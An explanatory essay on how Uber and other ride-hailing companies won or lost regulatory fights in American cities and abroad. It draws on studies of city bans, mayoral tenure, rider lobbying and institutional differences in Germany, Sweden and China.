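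Lee directly controlled taxi regulation because the city had moved it into a department that answered to the mayor. The head of that department told Flores Dewey and Rayle that City Hall clearly didn't want the department to claim authority over the new services. Hayashi asked the city's lawyers what she could enforce and never got an answer. According to Luxor Cab's manager, when taxi companies complained to her, she told them the problem was in Room 200, the mayor's office. Lee also urged the state to write rules quickly, and in July 2013 he proclaimed a "Lyft Day". His office would not discuss its role, so this account depends on other people's recollections. But a Sidecar founder and a taxi manager describe the mayor's part in much the same way, even though it helped one and hurt the other.

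Peevey, at the CPUC, had heard of Uber from his daughter, tried it and liked it. He took the matter away from Jack Hagan, the retired general who had issued the citations, and gave it to a policy director who had once driven a cab in the city and had a low opinion of the taxi industry. Several people involved said that Peevey and the director favoured a separate, lightly regulated category from the start. Hayashi, who spoke for the city's transport agency at the public workshop, left believing the state had already decided.

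Flores and Rayle give three reasons for the officials' sympathy: taxi service was bad and attempts to reform it had failed, the new services met a real demand, and the city's politicians agreed that San Francisco's prosperity depended on technology companies. Unemployment there was 8.9 percent in 2011. Lee also owed a political debt to Ron Conway, an investor whose firm had put money into Sidecar and who organised the group that made the largest contributions to Lee's 2011 campaign. The taxi trade had few resources to oppose the new services. San Francisco's voters had reserved medallions for working drivers and banned their sale in 1978, so the city had no equivalent of the New York investors who had hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake in each medallion.

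The companies' defiance kept the services running long enough for politicians to take an interest. Defiance alone probably would not have been enough. A petition with 6,000 names is small in a city of 800,000, and a hostile mayor could have sent inspectors after every Lyft driver for operating an unlicensed taxi.

### Washington, 2012: riders as a lobby

About a month after Uber began operating in Washington, D.C., Ron Linton, the chairman of the city's taxicab commission, booked one of its cars to a downtown hotel, where he had told inspectors to wait. They fined the driver $1,650 and impounded the car. Linton said Uber's drivers lacked the proper licences and commercial insurance, and charged by distance when limousines were supposed to charge by time.

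Few people in Washington denied that Uber was breaking the rules, but few wanted to defend the taxis either, according to Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*, an extract from a 2023 book by Katie Wells, Kafui Attoh and Declan Cullen. The city's cabs had adopted meters only in 2008, and just 20 could take a wheelchair. Drivers were notorious for passing Black passengers and avoiding Black neighbourhoods. One Black council member supported Uber because its cars served those neighbourhoods.

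In the summer of 2012, the city council was working on a bill to legalise the service. Its staff and Uber discussed a ban on surge pricing, a requirement that 10 percent of cars be wheelchair-accessible, and a minimum price for Uber rides. The council expected Uber to accept the minimum price, but the company changed its mind on the evening before the hearing. Kalanick emailed every Uber customer in the city and asked them to write to every council member. Within 24 hours, the council had reportedly received 50,000 emails and 37,000 tweets. The next day it removed the minimum price from the bill. In December it unanimously passed a law that created a separate class of service for cars booked by "digital dispatch" and exempted Uber from the taxi rules.

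Fewer people wrote than the 50,000 emails suggest. Washington's council has 13 members, so if each rider wrote to all of them and every copy was counted, fewer than 4,000 riders could have sent them. That is still a lot of people for a bill about limousine fares. A minimum price was also one of the easiest rules to campaign against, because riders would have paid it.

Uber used the method repeatedly after that. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating in 2014, Uber sent its riders the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds wrote to him within days, and he spent the weekend answering them. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. A temporary permit followed some weeks later. In Illinois, a petition against a restrictive bill gathered 25,000 signatures in its first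 hour, and the governor vetoed the bill.

A taxi company couldn't easily have rallied its passengers this way, because it seldom knew who they were. Uber had an email address for each of its riders and could send messages to their phones. Officials couldn't easily check the responses. In 2015 Uber delivered eight boxes of supposed petitions to regulators in St. Louis that held only bottles of water, according to *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, a critical article about the company's campaigns.

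### Portland, 2014: open defiance

In Portland, Oregon, Uber first tried to persuade the city to change an ordinance that blocked its limousine service. It ran a one-day promotion delivering free ice cream around the city, which Barry and Pollman explain gave it a list of likely supporters it could ask for help. Nearly 1,700 people signed a petition to let Uber operate, but the city did not change the rules.

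Uber campaigned for permission to operate in Portland, failed to get it, and launched UberX there anyway on 5 December 2014. Guests at the launch party could pose with protest signs or send the mayor a postcard, and more than 7,000 people signed a new petition in the first four hours. Lyft and Sidecar, by contrast, had tried to fit into an exemption in San Francisco.

The city resisted, and Flores Dewey and Rayle list it among the American places that cracked down on ride-hailing.

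### Why the penalties failed

Uber spent so little on opening in a city that it could afford to be thrown out. It risked some free rides and staff time in a confrontation that could win it a large market and a legal model to show the next city.

Uber also didn't own the cars, so when Washington's inspectors impounded one, the driver lost it. The $1,650 penalty could have deterred drivers earning a few dollars a trip, but a company can remove much of that deterrent by repaying the fine. In Paris, where police were fining drivers for an Uber service that a new law had made illegal, Uber repeatedly paid the fines. Its French manager said publicly that any driver who was fined should come to the company for support.

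Reimbursing drivers for fines can cost a company little. Suppose that inspectors catch one trip in a thousand and fine the driver $1,650. The average cost is $1.65 a trip, less than the $2 Uber would collect from a 20 percent commission on a $10 fare. For the company to lose money on such trips, inspectors would have to catch more drivers or impose higher fines. Uber made its drivers harder to catch by using software to hide its cars from officials, which led to a criminal investigation that Reuters reported in May 2017.

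Penalties on the companies were small compared with the money they were raising. The $20,000 citation in California was about 0.13 percent of the $15 million that Lyft raised in January 2013. Earlier orders had threatened Lyft and Sidecar with fines of up to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both, for each day of violation. The fines could have reached about $1.8 million a year, and nobody went to jail. The CPUC had few inspectors to spare because it also oversaw railways, electricity and gas, and it was being criticized for lax supervision after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people.

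California could have penalized the companies more heavily than it did, but its leaders chose to negotiate. Hagan told Flores Dewey and Rayle that he had threatened the companies with fines of $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, and with a police raid to seize their computers. Lyft could not have paid those fines for long.

These conditions were common in the United States, and TNCs usually won approval there. Regulators approved them in 31 of the country's 40 largest cities (77.5 percent), according to *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of how cities responded. Robotaxi companies would find it harder to operate before the law allows it, since an operator usually owns the expensive cars it puts on the street and needs permits that a state can withdraw.

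### Who spoke for riders and drivers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Usually the industry is an established one, such as the taxi fleets that pressed for limits on new cabs. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes "challenger capture", in which a newcomer gains this control instead. The newcomer first ignores the existing rules. Politicians then write separate rules for it, largely on its terms, while the old rules still apply to the incumbents.

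Riders and drivers were on the winning side of many of these fights, but they had little power of their own. They were numerous and scattered, and few would have organised a campaign over taxi law. Another party, usually Uber, spoke for them when its interests matched theirs, which Collier and colleagues call "surrogate representation".

Drivers wanted Uber to stay in business, and many willingly signed the petitions it sent them through the app. They also had complaints about Uber, but the app gave them no similar way to raise those. An earlier paper, *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017), examined drivers' own protests, most of which were about fare cuts. Many drew fewer than 30 people. The largest, in New York in 2014, drew more than a thousand and persuaded Uber to drop a rule that made its premium drivers accept cheaper trips, but not to restore the fares.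 City councils and state legislatures debated insurance and background checks at length but hardly addressed drivers' pay or benefits.

Riders' interests were closer to the company's, though not identical. The riders who wrote to Washington's council were answering a request about prices, but nobody sent a similar request on behalf of people in wheelchairs, who would have gained from the proposed 10 percent rule.

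### Overdue reform or a decision taken out of voters' hands?

The case for the companies begins with how long bad taxi rules had lasted. Licence holders lobby to keep limits on cabs because each of them gains a lot, while each passenger loses too little to bother opposing them. Barry and Pollman argue that a company like Uber can overcome this because it has a reason to fight the rules and makes it very easy for the public to join in. *Regulation Uber Alles*, a law journal article hostile to taxi regulation, describes the old trade as a set of city-approved cartels. San Francisco and Washington had both tried to reform their taxis before Uber arrived, with little success. People there could also try the new service before the law was settled, and they learned more from that than they would have from a consultant's forecast.

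Wells and colleagues take a very different view in Dissent, arguing that Uber turned a question about how to regulate cars for hire into a test of whether Washington was for or against innovation, and that the city gave up some of its power to govern. Officials can refuse a new service before it opens without taking anything from anyone, but once thousands of people ride in it and others earn money from it, refusing it means banning something people already rely on. Taxi drivers who had obeyed the rules, and in some cities borrowed heavily to do so, lost business to competitors who had not.

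Elected politicians had a say in these cases. Washington's council voted unanimously, and San Francisco's mayor overrode unelected regulators. They were under pressure from a situation the companies had created, but they could have decided otherwise, as some cities did. Barry and Pollman expect the method to make governments more responsive to business, particularly to companies with popular products, whether or not the changes those businesses want are good for the public.

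The companies have a much stronger case against some rules than others. Caps on the number of cabs had left people stranded for decades, and cities had shown little sign of lifting them on their own. But the caps didn't justify carrying passengers without proof of adequate insurance. When the CPUC allowed Uber, Lyft and Sidecar to keep operating in December 2012, it asked them to meet temporary insurance and safety requirements immediately. They resisted for weeks because they feared the temporary terms would become the industry standard.

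## Why some American cities banned ride-hailing and others did not

Taxi companies objected to Uber in every American city it entered, but most city governments let it stay. Paik and colleagues found that between 2011 and 2015, 62 of 174 cities (36 percent) banned UberX soon after it arrived. Because taxi companies objected everywhere, their objections can't explain why Portland, Oregon, sued Uber while Indianapolis left it alone.

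Paik and colleagues think much of the difference between cities comes from political competition, meaning how much a mayor has to worry about losing the next election. They argue that mayors who kept winning were freer to side with the taxi companies.

### Why a secure mayor might protect taxis

The argument has four steps:

- Taxi companies can't easily compete with a newcomer, because the city controls their fares and often the number of their cars. They lobby instead.
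- The mayor can help them. Mayors sign or veto ordinances, and they can appoint or remove the department heads who decide how strictly to enforce the existing rules.
- Ties between a mayor and local firms strengthen over the years. Taxi owners learn what the mayor worries about, and an organised trade can deliver votes more dependably than thousands of scattered riders.
- A mayor who might lose the next election has to care what those riders want. A mayor who has won four times can afford to annoy them.

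Time in office is a proxy here for both closeness to the taxi trade and lack of fear of the voters. If long-serving mayors did ban Uber more often, that alone wouldn't show which was responsible. A mayor's business ties also don't have to favour taxis, since Ed Lee's in San Francisco were to technology investors.

Paik and colleagues expected the pattern to be weaker in big cities and in cities with high unemployment. Big cities are more likely to have a consumer group or an expert who will publicly contradict the taxi companies, and a petition there can quickly collect thousands of signatures. Where unemployment is high, even a secure mayor has a reason to let Uber in, because it offers residents paid work as drivers.

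### Counting bans and mayors' terms

The researchers and three assistants searched 8,183 news articles from 2009 to 2015 for bans, along with court records and the companies' own announcements. Two of the researchers and one assistant then each classified every city independently. Their agreement score was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Statisticians usually call anything above 0.75 excellent.

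Some cities banned ride-hailing openly, with cease-and-desist letters followed by fines or arrests of drivers, or with a lawsuit. Others effectively banned it by passing rules so close to their taxi rules that at least one company left. *San Antonio regulations driving Uber out of town*, a statement from the R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, quotes a spokesman who blamed the "sheer number" of requirements in the city's ordinance for Uber's inability to operate effectively there.

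Uber complained most about the fingerprinting requirement. Drivers had to make an appointment at a police station and then wait four to eight weeks for the result, while Uber's own contractor finished a background check in two to four days. That delay may deter people who want to earn a bit of money this month.

Paik and colleagues measured political competition by the number of terms the mayor had won by the time UberX arrived. The average was two, and the range was one to ten. No city held a mayoral election between Uber's arrival and the government's first response, so taxi companies could not have responded to Uber by helping elect a friendlier mayor.

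They then fitted a logit model, a standard way to estimate how several traits together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × terms + the other traits, each with its own weight

Here p is the chance of a ban, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of one. For example, a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. The other traits included population, unemployment, taxi revenue, crime, the mayor's age and race, and how early Uber arrived. Seventeen cities had no figures for taxi revenue and eight had none for crime, which left 149 cities.

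### What they found

The estimate of b was 0.40, so each extra term multiplied the odds of a ban by about 1.5. The 95 percent interval for that multiplier runs from 1.1 to 2.0. For a city that was average in every respect, the model implies a chance of about 13 percent, and one more term added about 4 percentage points. (The chance for an average city is far below the overall rate of 36 percent because a minority of unusual cities, described below, account for many of the bans.)

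Paik and colleagues also tried a method that relies less on the exact form of the equation. They compared each city whose mayor had won three or more terms with a weighted average of otherwise similar cities with newer mayors. Bans were 19 percentage points more common under the long-serving mayors. The interval around that estimate runs from 1 to 40 points, so the true difference could be trivial or larger than the overall rate of bans.

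Measuring mayors' tenure in years rather than terms barely changed the result. Neither did leaving out Madison, Wisconsin, and Charleston, South Carolina, which both banned ride-hailing and each had a mayor who had won more than seven terms. The result also held when nine further traits, including income, education, voter turnout and car ownership, were added one at a time. None of the nine had a detectable effect of its own.

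One of those nine was whether the city had a "strong" mayor, who runs the government, or a "weak" one, who shares power with a professional manager. Strong-mayor cities didn't ban ride-hailing noticeably more or less often. But if mayors' ties to taxi firms drove the bans, those ties should have mattered most where the mayor had real power. Adding the type of mayor as a separate trait doesn't test whether each extra term in office had a larger effect under strong mayors.

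The expected exceptions also appeared. The table shows the model's predictions for a city whose mayor had won four terms. Cities are divided at the median population (about 145,000) and the median unemployment rate (about 10 percent).

| City with a four-term mayor | Predicted chance of a ban | Change with one more term |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller city | 46% | +16 points |
| Larger city | 11% | −1 point |
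| Low unemployment | 45% | +12 points |
| High unemployment | 18% | +2 points |

In the larger cities, a mayor's time in office made almost no difference. The theory therefore applies mainly to places like Charleston and explains little about New York or Chicago, where most of the famous fights took place.

These contrasts are also less certain than the main result. The interaction terms, which measure how much population and unemployment change the effect of tenure, have p-values of 0.053 and 0.051. If neither trait mattered, chance would produce results at least this strong about one time in twenty for each term. When both terms were included in the same model, the p-values rose to 0.060 and 0.082. The gap between 46 and 11 percent is therefore a reason to suspect that small and large cities differ, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

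### Big cities banned more often

Before any adjustment, larger cities banned ride-hailing more often than smaller ones. This seems to contradict the table, partly because the table describes cities with four-term mayors, and most mayors had served fewer terms. Taken at face value, the estimated relationship between population and the odds of a ban changes from positive to negative at just under two terms. An extra 100,000 people raised the odds by about 13 percent under a first-term mayor but lowered them by about a quarter under a fourth-term mayor.

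Bans correlated more strongly with several other traits than with the mayor's tenure. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.20 for tenure, 0.26 for both population and being a top tourist destination, and 0.32 for revenue per taxi company. Cities that Uber entered early banned it more often than cities it entered late (0.33). The strongest of these correlations was with being the first city in the state to get UberX (0.38).

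Population and order of entry no longer had a clear effect once the model controlled for the other factors, probably because the big cities that Uber entered early also tended to have many tourists and large taxi companies and to be the first UberX cities in their states. Being the first UberX city in a state still multiplied the odds of a ban by more than four. Being a top tourist city multiplied them by nearly 40, but only eight or nine cities qualified, and the interval around that estimate runs from 3 to almost 500.

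Paik and colleagues suggest that tourist cities were stricter because visitors don't know the streets or the drivers and need more protection. But tourism could also favour Uber. In *Stories of the Sharing Economy*, a dissertation based on interviews in four cities, DuPuis (2018) reports that the tourism bureau in Indianapolis welcomed the new services because they would help the city attract visitors and big events.

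Adding the mayor's tenure to the other traits improved the model only modestly. Its fit rose from 0.34 to 0.37 on a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. A mayor's job security probably affected some decisions, mostly in smaller cities, but the other traits accounted for most of what the model could explain.

### Was it always the city's decision, and was it always a ban?

The high rate of bans in the first city of each state points to a weakness in the study's design. Paik and colleagues treat every city as making its own choice about taxis and ride-hailing, but in some places a state body made it. In Nevada, for example, state agencies regulate taxis, so the tenure of a Las Vegas mayor can't have had much to do with the response there. State officials had intervened in some way in 15 of the 30 largest cities, according to *The Sharing Economy*, a survey by the National League of Cities,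 an association of local governments. Decisions that mayors didn't make would usually make a link between tenure and bans harder to detect, rather than create one. But they mean that the 36 percent figure only partly reflects what city governments chose.

The definition of a ban also depends on the companies' decisions. Lyft often left when a city ordered it to, while Uber had the money to stay and fight in court. If either company left after a city announced new rules, the city counted as having banned ride-hailing, even if Uber still operated there. Two cities with identical rules could therefore be classified differently because Lyft was willing to stay in only one of them. But when Paik and colleagues excluded the cities that had only driven companies out with rules, the results hardly changed.

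They recorded each city's first response, but some of these did not last. Portland sued Uber in December 2014 and got it to suspend service. Four months later the city introduced temporary rules and a 120-day trial, and in December 2015 its council voted 3–2 to make ride-hailing permanently legal, as DuPuis recounts. A strict first response like this may have been a way to gain time or make Uber negotiate, and a mayor could want either without wanting to save the taxi companies.

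The National League of Cities listed Austin among the places friendly to ride-hailing because the city had passed an ordinance allowing the services. But the council later voted 9–2 to require fingerprint checks, and Uber and Lyft pulled out in 2016, after the period that Paik and colleagues studied.

Other researchers' counts make the country look more or less hostile to ride-hailing, depending on what they counted. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that 77.5 percent of the 40 largest cities approved ride-hailing, so 22.5 percent did not, well under the 36 percent that started with a ban. The National League of Cities rated nine of the 30 largest cities favourable and the other 21 "mixed", but each rating combined a city's treatment of ride-hailing and of home rentals such as Airbnb, so a city could be rated mixed because of how it treated home rentals.

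### Party, ideology and density

Some Democrats as well as Republicans supported ride-hailing in 2014. By that summer, the Republican National Committee had taken up Uber's cause as a fight against regulation. That May, Chicago's council had approved an ordinance with no limits on ride-hailing fares or the number of drivers, and the city's Democratic mayor, Rahm Emanuel, had endorsed it. ABC News' *Why the Republican National Committee Is Obsessed With Uber* (2014) also quotes Maryland's Democratic governor, Martin O'Malley, who said that a 21st-century market shouldn't have to live with 20th-century rules.

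A survey of 50 large cities supports doubts that party explains how cities treated ride-hailing. *Ridescore 2014* (Graves, Moylan and colleagues, 2014) graded each city on how open it was to competition in cars for hire. The eight that failed included Philadelphia and Portland, in Democratic areas, and Omaha, Phoenix and San Antonio, in Republican ones, according to R Street Institute's *Republicans are only sometimes the party of Uber*. Austin, San Francisco and Washington, all liberal cities, did well.

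A pro-market think tank and a group that lobbies for start-ups conducted the survey and judged openness by their own standards. If anything, that makes the good grades for liberal cities more persuasive. A bigger drawback is that ride-hailing rules made up only 40 percent of the grade. Taxi rules made up another 40 percent and limousine rules 20 percent, so a city could get a poor overall grade even if it regulated Uber lightly.

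Paik and colleagues did not include the mayor's party in their model, so they did not measure its effect. They do give two good reasons to expect the effect to be small. About 60 percent of American cities keep party labels out of mayoral elections, and research they cite shows that party affects policy less in cities than in states, because residents who dislike a partisan mayor can move to the next town without changing jobs.

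The sharper disagreements were often among Democrats. In R Street Institute's *From MSNBC*, Moylan describes a labour-minded wing that wanted to regulate the companies and a younger, more technically minded wing that used them. Riccardi (2015), in *Democrats waver on Uber and the sharing economy*, reported for the Associated Press that New York's liberal mayor, Bill de Blasio, tried to limit the number of Uber drivers in July 2015, and that the state's more centrist governor, also a Democrat, rebuked him. Recording only a mayor's party would miss this kind of split, but a good measure of how much the mayor depended on unions might capture it.

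Moylan guessed that population density and consumer demand mattered more than ideology. Dense cities had the most to gain from the service, and they tend to elect Democrats, which would explain why Democrats often led in welcoming it. The evidence on bans gives this guess little support. When Paik and colleagues added density to their model, it had no detectable effect. They also compared taxi and Uber fares for the same five-mile trip in each city. Bans were somewhat rarer where Uber was cheaper relative to taxis, as one would expect if politicians responded to riders' potential savings, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish that the fare difference had any effect.

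### Taxi owners and taxi drivers

Taxi companies may have objected everywhere but had the strength to get their way only in some cities. The revenue figures in the study of bans fit this explanation. A one-standard-deviation increase in revenue per taxi company multiplied the odds of a ban by about four. A one-standard-deviation increase in the taxi trade's total revenue, with revenue per company unchanged, cut the odds by about two-thirds. That second increase means more companies, so bans were most likely where a few large firms took most of the money. A few large firms can organise a lobbying campaign much more easily than dozens of small ones.

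*Uber Über Regulation?* found that in the 40 largest cities, established interest groups "somewhat" limited how far regulators accepted ride-hailing companies. Even so, regulators mostly preferred the new companies and seldom enforced the old rules harshly. Taxi owners' strength evidently helped them a little, but in most big cities it didn't keep regulators from accepting ride-hailing.

Drivers may have mattered as much as owners. Wolf (2022), in *City Power in the Age of Silicon Valley*, found that almost half of the largest American cities did nothing to regulate Uber. Those that acted tended to have stricter taxi rules already, and they had seen drivers protest. Wolf, who openly sympathizes with the drivers, interprets the protests as a sign of a strong local alliance between unions and anti-poverty groups. The protests could also be partly a result of councils already considering regulation,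 since drivers have more reason to protest when a vote is near.

Existing taxi rules probably influenced cities' decisions through the people involved as well as through the law. A city that has inspected cabs and licensed drivers for decades has staff who know how to do it, and drivers and owners who have paid to comply and will be angry if a competitor doesn't have to. In Indianapolis, by contrast, people told DuPuis that the taxi service had never been good or large enough to be worth defending.

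Wolf also found that cities where Uber arrived later were more likely to respond forcefully, which seems to contradict the higher rate of bans in cities that Uber entered early. In *We Break It, You Buy It* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2022), Wolf argues that later cities learned from reports of drivers assaulting passengers, which gave them a reason to act. Both findings may be right, because Wolf compared the strength of regulation in large cities, while the study of bans recorded first reactions in places of every size. Officials in the first cities had no rules to copy from elsewhere, so ordering Uber to stop was the obvious response. Councils in big cities that Uber entered later could have read about both the assaults and other cities' remedies. Many of the last places Uber entered were small towns, which may not have thought the company worth opposing.

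The same learning happened within New York. In 2014, Uber defeated the council's first attempt to regulate it, partly by getting customers to write in. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represented yellow-cab drivers, then began organising Uber drivers too, arguing that they came from the same immigrant communities and had the same trouble making a living. By 2018, the two groups were campaigning together and the council had become much more willing to act, changes that a study ending in 2015 would have missed.

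### The stories people told about Uber

Councils were also deciding whether to see ride-hailing as a new way to get around, an unlicensed taxi company or a threat to drivers' wages, and each view suggested a different response. DuPuis argues that the prevailing view in a city came from the groups that usually held power there.

Business leaders had great influence in Indianapolis, and people there mostly described Uber as a useful addition to a limited transport system. The city let Uber operate without new rules. Distrust of outside corporations was common in Austin's politics, and residents there talked about community values, safety and the drivers. In Portland, where officials preferred to keep things as they were, the main complaint was that Uber had ignored the law. Washington didn't fit this pattern, because its unusual dependence on Congress should have shaped its response, but it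 behaved more like a city run by business interests.

With four cities and one exception, this is more a way to understand particular cases than a test. DuPuis was also still interviewing people in 2017, when they knew the outcome and scandals had damaged Uber's reputation. Someone who remembers Portland's objections as a matter of principle may be remembering the argument that won. But the interviews do record officials' reasons, which the statistics leave out. One was "They broke the law", a complaint about Uber's behavior that a lower fare didn't address.

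Painter (2020), in *Curb-sided*, puts more weight on how skillfully the companies framed ride-hailing. Before Uber, taxi firms and their regulators largely controlled taxi policy. The companies won over mayors and council members of quite different politics by talking about innovation, free markets and convenience. Where a city remained hostile, they took the same case to the state government. This helps explain why lenient rules eventually spread so widely. It doesn't explain as well why cities differed at the start, since Uber used much the same language in all of them.

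### Did letting Uber in serve the public?

Under the theory of political competition, a ban is a favour to taxi companies that harms the public. Paik and colleagues cite research that estimated riders' gains from UberX at almost $7 billion a year, and evidence of fewer drunk-driving deaths. They acknowledge that these were early effects. Ride-hailing companies were then paying bonuses to drivers and giving discounts to riders, and might stop once they dominated the market.

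If some bans were justified, the same statistics may partly reflect that a mayor with a safe seat can insist on an unpopular safety rule that a nervous first-term mayor would drop, as well as do favours for old friends. Paik and colleagues concede that entrenched politicians sometimes use their position for the public good, but their data don't separate the two kinds of mayor. For example, the data don't distinguish a city that held out for fingerprint checks because officials worried about assaults from one that did so because a taxi owner asked.

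Mayors facing close elections were under pressure from Uber as well as from riders, all of whom the company could email in an afternoon. *Disrupting Democracy* (2016), Public Citizen's critical account of Uber's fights with eight American cities, opens with Travis Kalanick comparing the company's expansion to an election campaign in which "the candidate is Uber". Kalanick added that because Uber was a product, it needed 98 percent of the vote rather than 51.

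## How the outcome differed outside the United States

Uber's American campaigns pressured elected city officials, whom its riders could email. Abroad, the company often faced a judge, a national ministry or an unelected official. Taxi companies made much the same complaint in most countries, so comparing the results helps show how much institutions mattered.

### The United States, Germany and Sweden

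According to *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018), the American version of UberX, in which people without commercial licenses drive their own cars, had not survived in any other rich democracy by 2018. In Europe, Uber called that service UberPop and used the name UberX for rides with commercially licensed drivers.

Thelen compared the United States, Germany and Sweden using interviews, government documents and 631 newspaper articles published up to June 2016, each scored for the issues it covered and the groups it mentioned. Competition with taxis came up often in all three countries, but the rest of the dispute differed.

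| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Consumer choice against taxi monopolies | Unfair competition by a company that broke the law | Unpaid tax |
| Who decided | City councils and state legislatures | Courts | National government |
| Winning alliance | Uber and its riders | Taxi associations, transport authorities and both main parties | Tax agency, unions and taxi companies |
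| Group mentioned most | City governments (28% of articles) | Taxi industry (58%) | National government (36%) |
| What survived by 2018 | UberX with ordinary drivers | Licensed drivers in Munich, ordinary taxis in Berlin | UberX with licensed drivers |

German taxi rules were much like American ones. Cities capped the number of cabs and made them serve all areas and hours. Uber opened a limousine service in Berlin in January 2013 without trouble, then added UberPop in April 2014. Taxi companies sued immediately. In Hamburg, Uber faced an injunction within days of opening that July. Taxi Deutschland, a national taxi-booking service, then sought a nationwide ban and won an injunction in September. Taxi companies ran sting operations to catch drivers, who risked very large fines. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

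The speed mattered because a ride-hailing service needs many idle cars to keep waits short. Few Germans would risk a fine to drive for UberPop, so even in Munich riders waited a long time, and Uber never gained loyal customers like those who defended it in Washington. Uber tried to make UberPop comply with German ride-sharing law, which capped drivers' earnings at 35 cents a kilometre, and most drivers lost interest.

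In Germany, the head of the Federal Cartel Office welcomed Uber's arrival, and the government's expert commission on monopolies warned against defending outdated business models. But ministers from both main parties condemned the company, and transport authorities treated taxis as part of the public transport network. Uber had gained time in California by claiming to be a technology company, but the European Court of Justice rejected that claim in December 2017. The court left each country free to apply its own taxi rules.

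Thelen credits the national taxi associations with much of the German outcome, because they acted before cities could start competing for Uber's service. The reach of the courts was probably just as important. Portland's city government also sued Uber within days, but its success had no effect in Seattle, which had different rules. Even an American association as well organised as the German ones would have had no single court to go to for a nationwide ruling.

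In Sweden, by contrast, a 1990 law had removed the caps on taxis, let companies set their own prices and allowed drivers to work freelance. The big taxi brands supplied bookings and a price list to small fleet owners for a monthly fee and a share of each fare, and mostly didn't own cars or employ drivers themselves. Uber was legally just another brand, and a cheaper one, since it took 20 percent of the fare where others took 35. The marketing head of Stockholm's oldest taxi company called its arrival good for the market.

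In Sweden, the problem was tax. Most taxi drivers had been employees of fleet owners, who withheld their tax, and taximeters recorded the fares. Uber collected fares through the Netherlands and sent 80 percent back to the driver, so the Swedish tax agency could not see the payments. Drivers still had to carry a taximeter, but they typically set it to a fixed 90 kronor whatever the trip. On a 300-krona ride, a driver would have received 240 kronor and recorded 90.

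Healthcare and pensions in Sweden depend more on tax revenue than on a person having a regular job, so Swedish unions worried less than American ones about whether Uber's drivers were employees and more about who would pay for the welfare state. After courts convicted 21 Uber drivers, politicians on the left and right became more critical of the company. Uber withdrew UberPop in May 2016. A government commission proposed keeping Uber legal but replacing the taximeter with equipment that could report app fares to the authorities, and in 2018 the government was preparing a similar law.

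Denmark had the same dispute about tax, but Uber left in 2017. The new Danish taxi law removed the cap on the number of taxis but required every cab to have a taximeter, seat sensors and video cameras. These requirements also applied to the app's cars, whereas the Swedish commission designed its remedy around the app. So an alliance built around tax does not by itself decide whether a company stays.

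Thelen's comparison rules out some simple explanations. Caps on taxis can't account for the results, because Germany and the United States both had them. Good public transport can't either, since Stockholm and New York both have it. The newspaper figures are weaker evidence. The American sample came from three newspapers, all based in New York or Washington. Both cities had their own fights over Uber, which probably inflates the share of articles that mention city governments. The Swedish sample had only 89 articles, so the 28 percent that mentioned tax authorities amounts to about 25. Most of the argument rests on the case histories, and with only three countries, other differences between them could also matter. Thelen suggests that one is wages, because few people will drive strangers around for modest pay where wages are fairly equal.

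### Which countries Uber entered first

*Spreading the sharing economy* (Kim and Suh, 2021) covers far more countries but addresses a narrower question. Kim and Suh recorded when Uber first launched anywhere in each country between 2010 and 2017. By 2017, it had reached 85 of 187 countries. They fitted a hazard model, the method Anil and Ellison used for American cities, to data from up to 142 countries.

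The study's main predictors of Uber's entry into a country were two World Bank scores, each running from −2.5 to 2.5. One measures the rule of law, roughly how far people trust and obey the law. The other measures regulatory quality, a government's ability to make clear, predictable rules that favour private business. A country one point higher on the rule of law was about twice as likely to get Uber at any given moment. A country one point higher on regulatory quality was 2.7 to 3.5 times as likely, depending on what else the model included. In the fullest version of the model, a country with twice the GDP was about 75 percent more likely to get Uber. Democracy, unemployment and schooling had no clear effect.

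Kim and Suh reason that a company whose own legal status is unsettled wants everything else to be predictable. That is plausible, but wealth could explain their data about as well. Countries with trusted courts also tend to be rich, and rich countries have more people with smartphones, bank cards and money for taxis. The model includes total GDP and population but not income per person or phone and card ownership. The two World Bank scores are so closely correlated (0.93) that Kim and Suh had to test them separately, so they cannot tell which one matters. India and the Philippines scored low but still got Uber early, in August 2013 and February 2014.

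The study also doesn't cover what happened after Uber launched in a country, so it counts both Germany and the United States as countries Uber entered, although German courts banned UberPop soon after it appeared. A reliable legal system may have made a country attractive to enter but also made a ban much harder to ignore.

### How Chinese taxi drivers won concessions

In China the main ride-hailing company is Didi, which bought Uber's Chinese business in 2016. Chinese taxi drivers had good reason to fear ride-hailing. In Qingdao, a coastal city of over 10 million people, the price of a taxi licence fell from 600,000 yuan in 2013 to 300,000 in mid-2015. But drivers there could not vote out a mayor, had no lobbyists and had little hope of challenging a policy in court.

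Taxi drivers in China went on strike. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025) draws on 339 interviews in 21 cities with drivers, officials, company managers and others. It describes drivers who already knew how to act together, because many came from the same county and lived in the same neighbourhood. At one time, over 40 percent of Shenzhen's taxi drivers came from a single county in Hunan province. When a passenger threatened one of these drivers, he called for help over the group's channel, and twenty others arrived within half an hour.

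Taxi drivers in Qingdao also timed their protests well. Before and during an international summit the city hosted in 2018, they held rallies near the airport and railway station and staged a strike that nearly emptied the central districts of taxis. More than 100 set off for Beijing in their cabs to petition the national government. Officials found these actions hard to punish because the drivers had only driven, or refused to drive, in certain places. The officials could also lose their own jobs over a serious disturbance. The city negotiated and put severe limits on ride-hailing, and in 2019 it ran a 100-day campaign of inspections.

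Taxi companies had less public ways to press their case. In Beijing, ten companies owned almost 60 percent of the city's roughly 70,000 cabs. Many of the city's taxi companies had begun as state enterprises, and local governments had relied on them to employ laid-off factory workers and farmers who had lost their land.

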